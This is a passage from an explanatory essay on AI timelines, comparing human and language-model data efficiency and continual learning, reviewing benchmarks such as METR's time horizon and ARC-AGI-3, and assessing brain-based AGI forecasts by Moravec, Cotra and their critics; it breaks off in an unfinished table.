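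Another approach is to train the network on something else before language. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) started networks on piano music, artificial grammars or other patterned sequences. The best of these networks needed about 60% of the usual number of tokens, including the music or grammar, to predict text equally well. Their scores on language tests hardly changed, though, and training first on English Wikipedia worked much better.

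If the gap is 10,000-fold, a tenfold saving closes a quarter of it on a logarithmic scale. The last column of this table gives that share for each result.

| Method | Saving in data | Share of a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Music or grammars first (Veitsman and colleagues) | 1.7 times | 6% |
| One large network with strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 2.1 times | 8% |
| Average of five networks, measured (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 times | 14% |
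| Unlimited computation, extrapolated (Kim and colleagues) | 5.17 times | 18% |
| Added training in mathematics (Kim and colleagues) | 17.5 times | 31% |

A forecaster can't simply multiply these savings together, because the methods may overlap and the experiments measured different things. The extrapolated figure is the most informative for forecasting. If it is right, no amount of computation used this way would come close to human data efficiency. But repeating text and averaging networks are crude uses of computation. A person who hears a surprising remark may connect it with what she already knows, imagine what would follow and ask about it the next day.

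### Children learn faster as they go

Part of the human advantage seems to build up during childhood. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analyzed parents' repeated reports of which words their children could say. The data covered 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with her age:

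odds = constant × age^κ

The constant depends on the child and the word. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double between 15 and 30 months. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, the odds would increase about 1,500-fold over the same period. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times.

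Frank then trained models with the GPT-2 design, a small one from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children. Their κ stayed near 1.

He suggests that learning may accelerate because children's memory and processing speed improve as their brains mature, and because the language they already know helps them work out new words. Because the formula uses age, it can't separate these two effects. Parents' reports also depend on how well a child can pronounce words, which improves with age. A child adopted into a new country at five would make a useful comparison, because she starts the new language with a more mature brain than an infant's and no vocabulary in it, though she already knows what words are for.

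The GPT-2 models may have been too small and too briefly trained to start learning faster. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the circuits a model needs for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 19 times a child's total. Larger models do learn new words from a few examples in their input, but only after training on much more data than children need, so part of the question is why children reach that stage so early.

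### What would tell the explanations apart?

If people owe their efficiency to inherited structure, a network with the right starting weights should learn language from 100 million words. Veitsman and colleagues tested only a few convenient substitutes for that structure, so their modest result is weak evidence against this idea. A stronger test would be to search for good starting weights over many rounds of training and then measure how little language a network with those weights needs. How much structure newborns have is a separate dispute.

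If people need less data because their input is richer, a model that can also see and act should need fewer words. Results from BabyLM are discouraging so far. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in the track for text with images beat its baselines, and that no entry that learned by interacting with a larger model beat the text-only entries. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a toddler sees and does in a day, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image features they supplied may have held entrants back. A better experiment would train one model on video and sound from cameras that children wear, and another on transcripts of the same hours. If the first model needed far fewer words to reach the same level, the missing input would explain much of the gap between people and language models.

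Bazin and colleagues offer some evidence against the version of this explanation in which speech to children is unusually good teaching material. They found that realistic child-directed data had mixed effects on models' scores. The winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025 did not use any such data.

If people need less data because they do more computation per word, models' need for data should keep falling as developers use more computation per word. The five-network average used close to 10^12 FLOP per distinct word, assuming about 16 passes over the text. Experiments at 10^14 FLOP per distinct word would reach the brain's range, even after a generous allowance for everything else the brain does. If the data savings level off near fivefold, as Kim and colleagues' curves suggest, this kind of extra computation doesn't explain why people need so little data.

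A better learning rule should outperform other rules when the data, network and computation are the same. Prospective configuration has done this on small problems, and training with it on BabyLM's 100 million words would show whether it also does so on language. More than one of the explanations can also be true. A better rule might work because it does more computation on each example, and inherited structure might let a child benefit from seeing and touching.

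### What the gap means for a timeline

Kim and colleagues cite growth rates of fourfold a year for pretraining computation and 3% a year for web text. At those rates, the computation available per word rises 10,000-fold in about seven years. If some method better than averaging networks could use that computation in place of data, forecasts based on computing power would not need a separate allowance for data.

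If people learn from less data because they have a better learning rule, the timeline depends mainly on when somebody discovers that rule. If people instead inherit useful structure, the data gap is less alarming than it looks, because pretraining partly replaces what evolution did for the brain. A developer would pay for pretraining once and could then copy the trained model for free. If richer input matters most, developers need video, simulated worlds and perhaps robots, and collecting physical experience could take years however many chips they own.

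Text alone probably can't provide enough data to train the largest models in Cotra's forecast. Her brain-sized model with a one-second horizon needs about 6.5 × 10^14 samples. At three or four words each, that is around 2 × 10^15 words, some 300 times what Llama 3.2 3B used. If the supply of web text grows 3% a year, it takes 23 years to double. If nothing can replace human text, there won't be enough data to train such a model until long after someone could afford the computation.

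To get more training data, developers can pay experts to write out solutions, have one model produce text for another, as Edman and Fraser did, or let a model practice, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing five million games against itself. A company can also tolerate very inefficient learning, because it trains a model once and then runs many copies. Suppose a skill takes a person 1,000 hours of practice and a model 10,000 times as much. Ten thousand copies working at ten times human speed would finish in 100 hours, if developers could merge what the copies learned. The data gap would then amount to a need for more computation, which Cotra's formula already includes, and it would delay AGI only as long as that computation stayed too expensive.

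Practice on this scale works only for tasks that a computer can set and mark quickly, such as much of programming and mathematics. When a single attempt takes years, as a clinical trial can, a model would have to learn from a few examples, as people do, or apply what it had learned from faster tasks.

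## What does a short test miss about learning over years?

An accounting firm that hires a graduate expects her to be far more useful in a year, once she knows its clients, its systems and the habits of its staff. A short test can't measure a model's ability to improve like this. The test lasts minutes to hours and shows what the model can do now, with fixed weights. Researchers call this ability continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from ongoing experience without the loss of earlier skills.

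### The same first month

Suppose the firm gives the graduate and a language model the same job, preparing monthly accounts for thirty small businesses. The model probably does better on the first day. It can answer more questions about tax law than she can, and it can draft a set of accounts in minutes.

In the first week, a manager tells them both that one client, a bakery, records its refunds a month late. The graduate remembers this. The model can use the remark as long as it stays in the input, which is called in-context learning, but the model's weights don't change. When the next session starts with an empty input, the model has no record of the remark.

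The firm then lets the model keep notes. The model adds a line about the bakery to a file, and a program copies the file into the model's input at the start of each session. This works well for single facts, but by the end of the month the file has hundreds of entries, some out of date, and the program may have to estimate which ones matter for the task. Meanwhile, the graduate has learned things that nobody told her and that she would find hard to write down. She has seen enough restaurants' books to notice when a set looks odd, and she works faster on each new restaurant.

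The firm could also fine-tune the model with more gradient-based training on records of the month's work. The lessons would then be in the weights, so the model wouldn't have to reread them. But somebody has to decide which of the model's actions were worth repeating, and one month at one firm provides little data. The firm would also need its own version of the model to keep its clients' affairs private. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists the cost and difficulty of updating weights often, or differently for each user, as practical obstacles.

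### How the brain makes a memory last

In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remembered much of his earlier life, but he forgot new events within minutes. His case suggested that the brain needs the hippocampus to form new memories of events but keeps many older memories elsewhere, mainly in the cortex.

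In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed a reason for the brain to have two learning systems. The hippocampus stores an experience quickly. Later, often during sleep, it replays the experience, and the cortex learns a little from each replay. Because these replays are mixed with other experiences, the cortex can fit the new memory in with existing knowledge. This gradual transfer, called consolidation, can take from days to years.

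A file of notes does part of what the hippocampus does, storing a lesson at once and supplying it later. But in an ordinary memory system, the notes never change the model's weights. Context distillation comes closer to consolidation, because developers train the model to give the same answers without a document as it gave with the document in its input.

| Method | Where the lesson is kept | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
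|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The model's input | At once | The lesson disappears with the input |
| Notes | A text file | When a program loads them | The model must find and reread them |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | After a training run | Training can damage earlier skills |
| Hippocampus and cortex | The hippocampus, then increasingly the cortex | At once, with consolidation over days to years | People still forget |

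Even a model with all three methods would differ from a brain. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that synapses change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime. A language model has a sharp boundary between its input, which changes with every word, and its weights, which stay fixed until somebody trains it again. The essay leaves open whether developers can get by with transferring lessons across that boundary or will have to remove it.

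### Why new training overwrites old skills

A very small network shows why it matters to mix old experience with new. Suppose it has two weights, p and q, and charges p to deliver a domestic parcel and p + q to deliver one overseas. Overseas delivery should cost $20 and domestic delivery should be free.

1. The network trains only on overseas parcels and reaches p = 10 and q = 10, which gives the correct $20.
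2. It then trains only on domestic parcels, which use p alone. The charge is $10 too high, so training lowers p to 0.
3. Domestic delivery is now free, but the overseas charge has fallen to $10. The domestic examples contained no sign that overseas parcels also depended on p.

One pair of weights, p = 0 and q = 20, gives the correct charge for both kinds of parcel, and alternating between the two kinds moves the weights toward it. The next overseas parcel raises both weights by 5, and the next domestic parcel brings p back to 0. The overseas charge is now $15, and each further round halves the remaining error.

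Larger networks have the same problem wherever two skills share weights. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums that involved adding 1, then on sums that involved adding 2, and it rapidly lost the ability to do the first set. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old data into the new training, but storing and replaying everything becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows.

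Modern language models are less prone to this forgetting. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, wider networks forget less, partly because the changes they make for different tasks overlap less, and pretrained networks forget less than networks that start from random weights. Much of the old knowledge often survives in the earlier layers, so retraining the last layers a little can recover it. Developers already train language models in several stages on very different data, which would be pointless if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

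According to the essay, a bigger weakness of language models is how little their old learning speeds up new learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they learn an entirely new field less efficiently and reliably than that much practice would suggest.

### What METR's time horizon measures

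The best-known figures for how long a task AI can complete come from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and few day-long tasks has a 50% time horizon of two hours. The two hours refer to how long the tasks take skilled people, and the model may finish much sooner.

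METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust.

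METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that can be scored, usually by a program. They leave out much of what makes a job hard, such as colleagues who change their minds and mistakes that are discovered months later. Each task also starts from scratch, and the people METR times have the right skills but don't know the particular project.

That unfamiliarity makes a large difference. In 2025 METR compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of its own code on the same repairs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take a maintainer about one to three hours. The comparison covered only a few repairs in one organization's code, so the ratio may differ elsewhere, but much of a maintainer's value evidently comes from having worked on the project before.

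Byrnes doubts that even an eight-hour task in METR's collection requires a model to learn anything. He imagines a person who has read two billion lines of code, which he estimates would take 100 years of reading day and night. He argues that she could do these tasks by combining things she already knew.

His objection should weaken as the tasks get longer. METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 165 days on its older set of tasks. At the faster rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about two and a half years. A task that takes a skilled newcomer a year almost always involves learning along the way. A model that could do it would have to learn too, or already know everything the newcomer had to find out.

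### Cotra's horizon length is a different quantity

Cotra's horizon length is an assumption about how much experience a learner needs for each useful training signal, whereas METR's time horizon is measured on a finished model. A longer time horizon shows that AI has become more capable, but a forecaster who mistook it for horizon length would conclude that AGI needs more compute to train. Entering METR's 16 hours into Cotra's formula in place of one second would multiply the compute requirement by 57,600 and, if compute grew fourfold a year, delay the predicted arrival of AGI by about eight years.

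If a model that trained mostly on short lessons can complete long tasks, then those tasks didn't need long lessons, which favors the shorter horizons in Cotra's range. METR's results support this conclusion for self-contained programming tasks. They are much weaker evidence about jobs in which a person spends the first six months learning how the workplace operates.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning within a session

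Other researchers try to test learning directly. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI competitions, defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. The definition follows the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. By this definition, a model that knew every existing profession but learned new ones slowly would not count as AGI.

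In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to try actions, watch what changes, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with human players, so a system that tries everything at random scores poorly even if it eventually wins.

People can solve all of the games, but this kind of baseline may describe a group better than an individual. Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* reports that on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, 400 people averaged 66%, although the combined answers of five to ten people would include every correct solution.

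At the March release, ARC Prize's best result for a leading AI model was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra got that score with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare different companies' models. A harness is the program that connects a model to the games. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's input, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

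This is strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game without changing its weights. The difference between the two harnesses also suggests that performance depends heavily on how a system manages its memory outside the weights. Some of the improvement since March may come from training on similar games. The bigger limitation in comparing this with a career is that a game ends after one session, and the player doesn't have to remember it a month later or use it to understand a harder subject.

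### Does a model get better at its job?

Most benchmarks can't show whether a model improves from one task to the next. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) compared using them to wiping a person's memory after everything she does. Giving a model existing test questions in sequence wouldn't solve this, because their designers made them independent, so answering one doesn't help with the next.

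*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests models on sequences of tasks that share a pattern the model has to discover. In one sequence, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The model may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

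The researchers ran each system twice, once with its memory and once with the memory reset before every question, and calculated

gain = (reward with memory − reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without).

If a system scores 40% of the maximum without memory and 55% with it, it has gained 15 of the remaining 60 points, or 25%. This calculation separates learning from ability the model already had.

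Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average gain across six kinds of task, 25.4%, using the simplest method, which was to keep the whole history in its input. More elaborate memory often gave worse results. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its plain history but only 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, at more than three times the cost. In a sales forecasting task, one model learned that its forecast was too high, lowered it, and then learned that the new forecast was too low. It went back to the original mistake instead of choosing something in between.

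These models date from early 2026, and Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes the weights. The maximum reward is not a human score, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean a model learned a quarter of what a person would.

A test with more recent models found that memory saved time but barely improved the final result. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five AI agents sequences of related machine learning problems, usually allowing 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and another started every problem without them. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the copies with memory led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still doing better with memory than without it.

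The copies with memory reached a first working solution sooner in every case, by about nine minutes for the agents based on Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. For most agents, the benefit grew with experience in the artificial problems, where the shared structure was clearest. Qin and colleagues also gave agents notes with relevant or irrelevant lessons. Relevant notes changed how the agents started and searched, but did not consistently improve their final answers.

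Memory might matter more in work that a fresh agent can't finish in half an hour. The researchers ran most comparisons only once, so small differences between agents mean little. But these agents mainly became faster, and the accounting firm expects its graduate to become better as well.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. Professionals wrote its 120 sequences of five assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one sequence, a chip engineer lists the bug fixes missing from an old processor design, tests a suspected fault, adapts the fixes, checks the chip's security and finally writes a notice for customers. Later assignments depend on findings from earlier ones. Agents can keep notes and skills, but their weights stay fixed.

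The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback. It passed the first assignment in 86% of the sequences and completed all five in 23%. If every assignment had been as easy as the first and mistakes had been independent, it would have completed about 47% of the sequences. The agent may have done worse on later assignments because it learned poorly or because they have longer checklists. *Continual Learning Exam* suggests separating these explanations by repeating the test with the agent's accumulated knowledge reset before each sequence. Without that comparison, its results show that agents often fail at long series of related work, but not how much they learn from experience.

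### Can a model learn to keep learning by imitation?

Byrnes argued in 2026 that pretraining can't give a model people's ability to keep learning throughout their lives. The opposing argument is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people write, so the model might pick up this ability along with everything else.

He uses "continual learning" to mean the way a 15-year-old grows into a world expert by 35, or the way DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself. This goes beyond remembering facts about a bakery. The person and AlphaZero both acquire new ways of seeing a problem, which make further ones possible. He thinks no set of notes could replace the person's 20 years of learning.

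Byrnes illustrates the argument with a deep Q-network, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error, changing its weights as it goes. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each move the network makes as it improves at Breakout over a million steps, then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes accepts that the transformer might play well, but he doesn't think it would keep improving over the next ten million moves, past anything it had seen, as a real learning algorithm can.

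1. The original program improves through a very long series of weight changes, each building on the ones before.
2. A transformer with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary activity.
3. Training can find only what a transformer is able to compute with fixed weights, and Byrnes doubts that this includes running a different, large learning algorithm for millions of steps.

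An ideal imitator that could search through every possible program would find the learning algorithm, but real developers don't have enough computing power for that search. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry out those steps and update the weights.

He applies the same reasoning to language models in another thought experiment. Developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put textbooks on the subject in its input. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't build on the subject, because each concept depends on others it doesn't know, as eigenvectors depend on matrices and matrix multiplication. A student would study for weeks, and her synapses would change until she understood the sentences. The model would read every page with the same weights, and its fixed number of layers would limit how many new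 ideas it could build on one another before it produced a word.

Byrnes intends this as a narrow point about imitation, and he says it doesn't follow that language models are unintelligent or could never lead to superintelligence. He also accepts that in-context learning might reproduce what people learn in a minute.

### Writing, retraining and shorter tasks

Some critics reply that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing. It can work out what a matrix is, write an explanation tailored to itself, and read that explanation before moving on to eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing explanations that help later. Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more pages of the textbook. If a student could send her finished notes back in time to before she took the course, her earlier self would still need weeks to understand them.

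The critics are right that a model can write down a conclusion and use it later without working it out again, as it does when it solves a long mathematics problem. Whether a model can learn a whole new subject this way is an empirical question, and nobody seems to have run the linear algebra experiment.

Smaller experiments haven't settled the question. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on records of reinforcement learning programs as they improved. The transformers then improved with practice on related tasks while their weights stayed fixed. Byrnes suspects that such models learn the solutions in the records, not how to find new ones, much as someone can beat a video game quickly after watching a friend discover the trick. He suggests cutting off the training records before the original program has finished improving and checking whether the imitator improves past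 that point. One reader of his argument tried something similar, training a small network on 50-step runs of a program that learns which slot machine pays best. The network kept learning until step 100. But that program only has to keep track of a few averages, so the result is weak evidence about learning a profession.

Other critics accept that the weights must change but think ordinary methods can change them. A model could learn in context for a few weeks or months, and then its developers could fine-tune it on its best work or distill the lessons into its weights. Cursor, which makes programming tools, already trains its Composer model on users' sessions and updates it as often as every five hours. One researcher who shares Byrnes's doubts about in-context learning now leans toward betting that slightly cleverer fine-tuning will be enough, because his earlier skepticism made his predictions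 worse.

Periodic fine-tuning doesn't contradict the argument about imitation, since the learning would come from the training program. Separately, Byrnes doubts fine-tuning because he thinks a closed group of language models couldn't come up with useful new concepts and get them into their own weights.

Supporters of external memory think developers can get most of the benefit without updating the weights during use. A developer could have a model do a task, write notes and use them on a related task, and then reward it for success on both. This training would teach the model what is worth writing down. It might correct the kind of mistake Asawa and colleagues observed, because most of today's models have had little direct training in keeping notes for later tasks.

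The most practical reply is that much valuable work needs little new learning. A firm can divide a year of accounting into thousands of short tasks and give the model the relevant records for each. Some critics think even AI research could make a lot of progress with concepts that models already know. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* similarly argues that models have appeared to reach new insights in mathematics, even though a person may learn a new area of it more efficiently. Splitting up the work is harder when nobody knows in advance which details will matter, as when an accountant notices that this year's figures don't fit what a client told her two years ago.

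### What each side predicts

Byrnes expects language models with fixed weights to keep struggling with tasks that require many connected ideas absent from their training data, even with longer inputs and better notes. He also expects someone to eventually invent an algorithm for real continual learning, which will change the weights as the system gains experience. The linear algebra experiment would test his argument directly. If a model did original work in a subject that appeared only in its input, his argument would be much weaker.

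People who favor notes and long inputs expect scores on continual learning benchmarks to rise without any theoretical breakthrough, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. They should also expect the advantage of memory to appear in final results, which it mostly did not for Qin and colleagues. If periodic fine-tuning is the solution, a model trained on a month of a firm's work should outperform the same model with a file of notes, without getting worse at anything else. If short tasks are enough, companies should be able to automate most of a job while continual learning remains poor.

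So far, models have become much better at learning within a session, but they improve only modestly and unevenly from one task to the next. Many of the benchmark sequences contain only three to five tasks, and none of the benchmarks shows what would happen over several years.

Byrnes also points out that a system that keeps learning may fail a test today and pass it later. A 15-year-old's failing score on a cardiology exam would be a poor predictor of what she could do at 35. A low score is more informative about a model with fixed weights, because the model will stay roughly that good until somebody changes its weights or its tools. An early brain-like AI might do worse than language models on every benchmark and then overtake them after enough experience. A forecaster who followed only the benchmarks would not expect this. Safety tests could also go out of date, since a system that was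 harmless at release might later learn something dangerous. Testers would have to give such a system a job and retest it every few months.

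## How have forecasts built on the brain turned out?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec projected that machines would reach human-level intelligence in about 2010. He estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, starting from the retina, the part whose computations scientists understood best. He then extended a graph of past computing power to estimate when supercomputers would reach that speed.

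Supercomputers passed that speed before 2010, and in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* Yudkowsky gives Moravec credit for it, but human-level machines didn't follow. A better figure for the brain wouldn't have made the forecast correct. Carlsmith's central estimate is a hundred times higher than Moravec's, but if computers become a thousand times faster every ten years, using it would have delayed the date by less than seven years, to about 2017.

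Moravec left out training, which was easier to overlook in 1988 than it is now. Programmers then wrote a chess program, perhaps ran some trials to adjust how it valued a knight, and let it play. Researchers could train neural networks only a few layers deep. As late as 2007, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models, because nobody had a standard way to turn much more computation into a better result. But including training would not have fixed the forecast. A billion seconds (about 30 years) at Moravec's rate for the brain is 10^22 FLOP, and AlphaStar used ten times that in 2019. Moravec also left out the need to know what to run on the computer, which was the larger omission.

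In 1999, Moravec moved his date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made similar calculations around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s, so their forecasts cannot be judged yet.

### Cotra's dates

Cotra's 2020 forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, though summaries of her median vary by a few years. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. In his 2026 post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guesses that her timeline has shortened since then. He considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

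Nobody has built an AGI, so Alexander can only compare an old forecast with newer ones. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. Cotra gave transformative AI only a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2032, but if it arrives in 2050, her median will prove more accurate than the ones that replaced it. For now, people can check only the inputs to her forecast, especially the growth of computation and the improvement of algorithms.

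### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the method was wrong whatever numbers went into it, because the amount of a resource that a process uses depends on how the process works. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction sounds absurd because people know how differently brains and computers use energy. Neurons use it to pump ions across their membranes, while chips use it to switch currents through transistors. Brains and machines may use computation just as differently, and Yudkowsky thinks comparing their computation sounds more reasonable only because nobody knows the details.

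Yudkowsky doesn't believe that choosing a better biological quantity solves the problem. Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain. Around 2006, someone else estimated the computation in evolution at about 10^43 operations. Cotra then estimated the computation needed to train a network the size of a brain. Each new forecaster corrected an earlier omission but still assumed that the builders of AGI would use computation in the way the forecaster described. Yudkowsky says he could tell at the time that the evolutionary figure was far too high, because rerunning evolution is what someone with no idea how to design a mind would do. Knowledge accumulates, so later methods should need less computation.

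Cotra's model does allow for better algorithms, by halving the computation required every two to three years. But a new method can make something possible that no affordable amount of extra computation would have achieved with older methods. To Yudkowsky, the model's halving rate seemed to imply that someone with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of a decade later, by using 8 to 16 times as much computation. He found this hard to believe, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to work out how to train deep networks.

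He was also suspicious of Cotra's 2020 median forecast of around 2050, because the writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied that Cotra's method sets only a soft upper bound, so it doesn't depend on AGI coming from a giant network trained by today's methods. A route that needs less compute would only make AGI arrive sooner.

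The bound holds only if the giant training run would work. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at around the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that a similar design would probably work with decades of further innovation.

He also answered the point about 20 watts. He would take energy seriously as a guide if AI had improved steadily as it used more energy, if it had begun to match insects when it used about as much energy as an insect, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation meets similar conditions. This is a good reason to measure progress toward AGI in computation, but it doesn't show how much computation is enough, which forecasters had hoped to estimate from the brain.

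Karnofsky's own median was forty years away, not thirty, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within fifteen. He also defended Moravec's forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 as impressive, since most people in 1988 would have said it was too remote to think about.

The evidence since 2021 favors Yudkowsky and Karnofsky on different points. METR's time horizons show that progress continued after GPT-4, and developers still train large neural networks by gradient-based methods. They have also added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's prediction about the unmodified GPT design, but Karnofsky's looser version has held up better.

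Yudkowsky was right that new knowledge would reduce the computation needed for training faster than Cotra assumed. His example was mixture-of-experts, a design that divides a network into parts and runs only some of them on each token, although he doubted it would lead anywhere. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek used this design, among other improvements, to train its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta needed 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1. But the saving acted as a multiplier on computation, so Cotra could have represented it in her model by entering a higher number.

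Karnofsky's bound has not been contradicted, but it has hardly been tested so far. AGI arriving in any year before the 2050s would be consistent with it. It would fail only if companies could afford the giant training runs and still got nothing transformative from them.

### The growth rate was too low

Alexander's post-mortem relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who graded Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. Davidson built it for Open Philanthropy to study how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which Alexander says moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

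Both models forecast effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company uses 3.6 times as much training compute as a year ago, and its algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown 10.8-fold. Alexander estimates that effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecasts. The gap is larger in Crox's figures for Davidson's model. The first two numbers in that model's column follow from its settings.

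| Growth per year | Davidson's model | Epoch AI's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.9 times | 4 to 5 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.25 times | 3 times |
| Effective compute | about 2.5 times | about 12 times |

Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithms, since the forecasters expected them to improve by 30% a year but they improved by 200%. With his totals, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. With Crox's figures, they account for about half, and the rest comes from underestimating how fast companies would increase their training compute.

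Cotra took her starting rate of algorithmic progress from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then lowered it. They had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress toward a transformative model because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark, and because such a model might need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language. But later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to gain, than on easy tasks like the one Hernandez and Brown studied.

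Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that her estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper on image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that she had used a single value for it. A range of values would have shown how much the forecast date depended on this input and given more probability to an early arrival.

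The corrected rate is uncertain too. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites the usual estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, which mainly covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. For 2023 to 2025, it finds that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. But catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, because later developers can copy published methods and train on text from a better model, so the higher figure can't simply replace the threefold rate in a forecast of AGI.

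### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. Correcting the growth rates moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the effective compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP would have moved it to 2032 on its own, and the two changes together gave late 2028. Crox's headline date of about 2030 also allows for slower scenarios, in which spending and research run into limits. That date depends on both changes, although Alexander attributes it to the corrected growth rates.

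The lower requirement is based mostly on existing AI. Davidson had reached 10^36 by the same kind of reasoning as Cotra. Crox instead guessed that the best systems of late 2024, which he estimated at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then used Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating a few percent of tasks to automating all of them. Davidson had based that estimate partly on how animals' behavior varies with brain size, so the lower requirement still depends slightly on biology.

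Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data, and his scenarios range from 1% to 10%. His result's agreement with other current forecasts is therefore weaker evidence for Cotra's method than Alexander suggests. Correcting only the growth rates still puts the model's forecast several years after 2030, and the rest of the change comes from replacing the brain-based requirement.

### How much work did the brain do in the forecast?

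Alexander also argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. He says the highest and lowest cancel out, so a forecaster could keep only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days and get almost the same date. This is plausible because that anchor lay near the middle of Cotra's distribution, but removing anchors from both ends at once is a weak test of whether they matter.

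The next table gives a stronger one. It shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's medians if it started at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grew at a constant rate. Cotra let growth change over time, so these aren't her dates.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | 2.5 times a year | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
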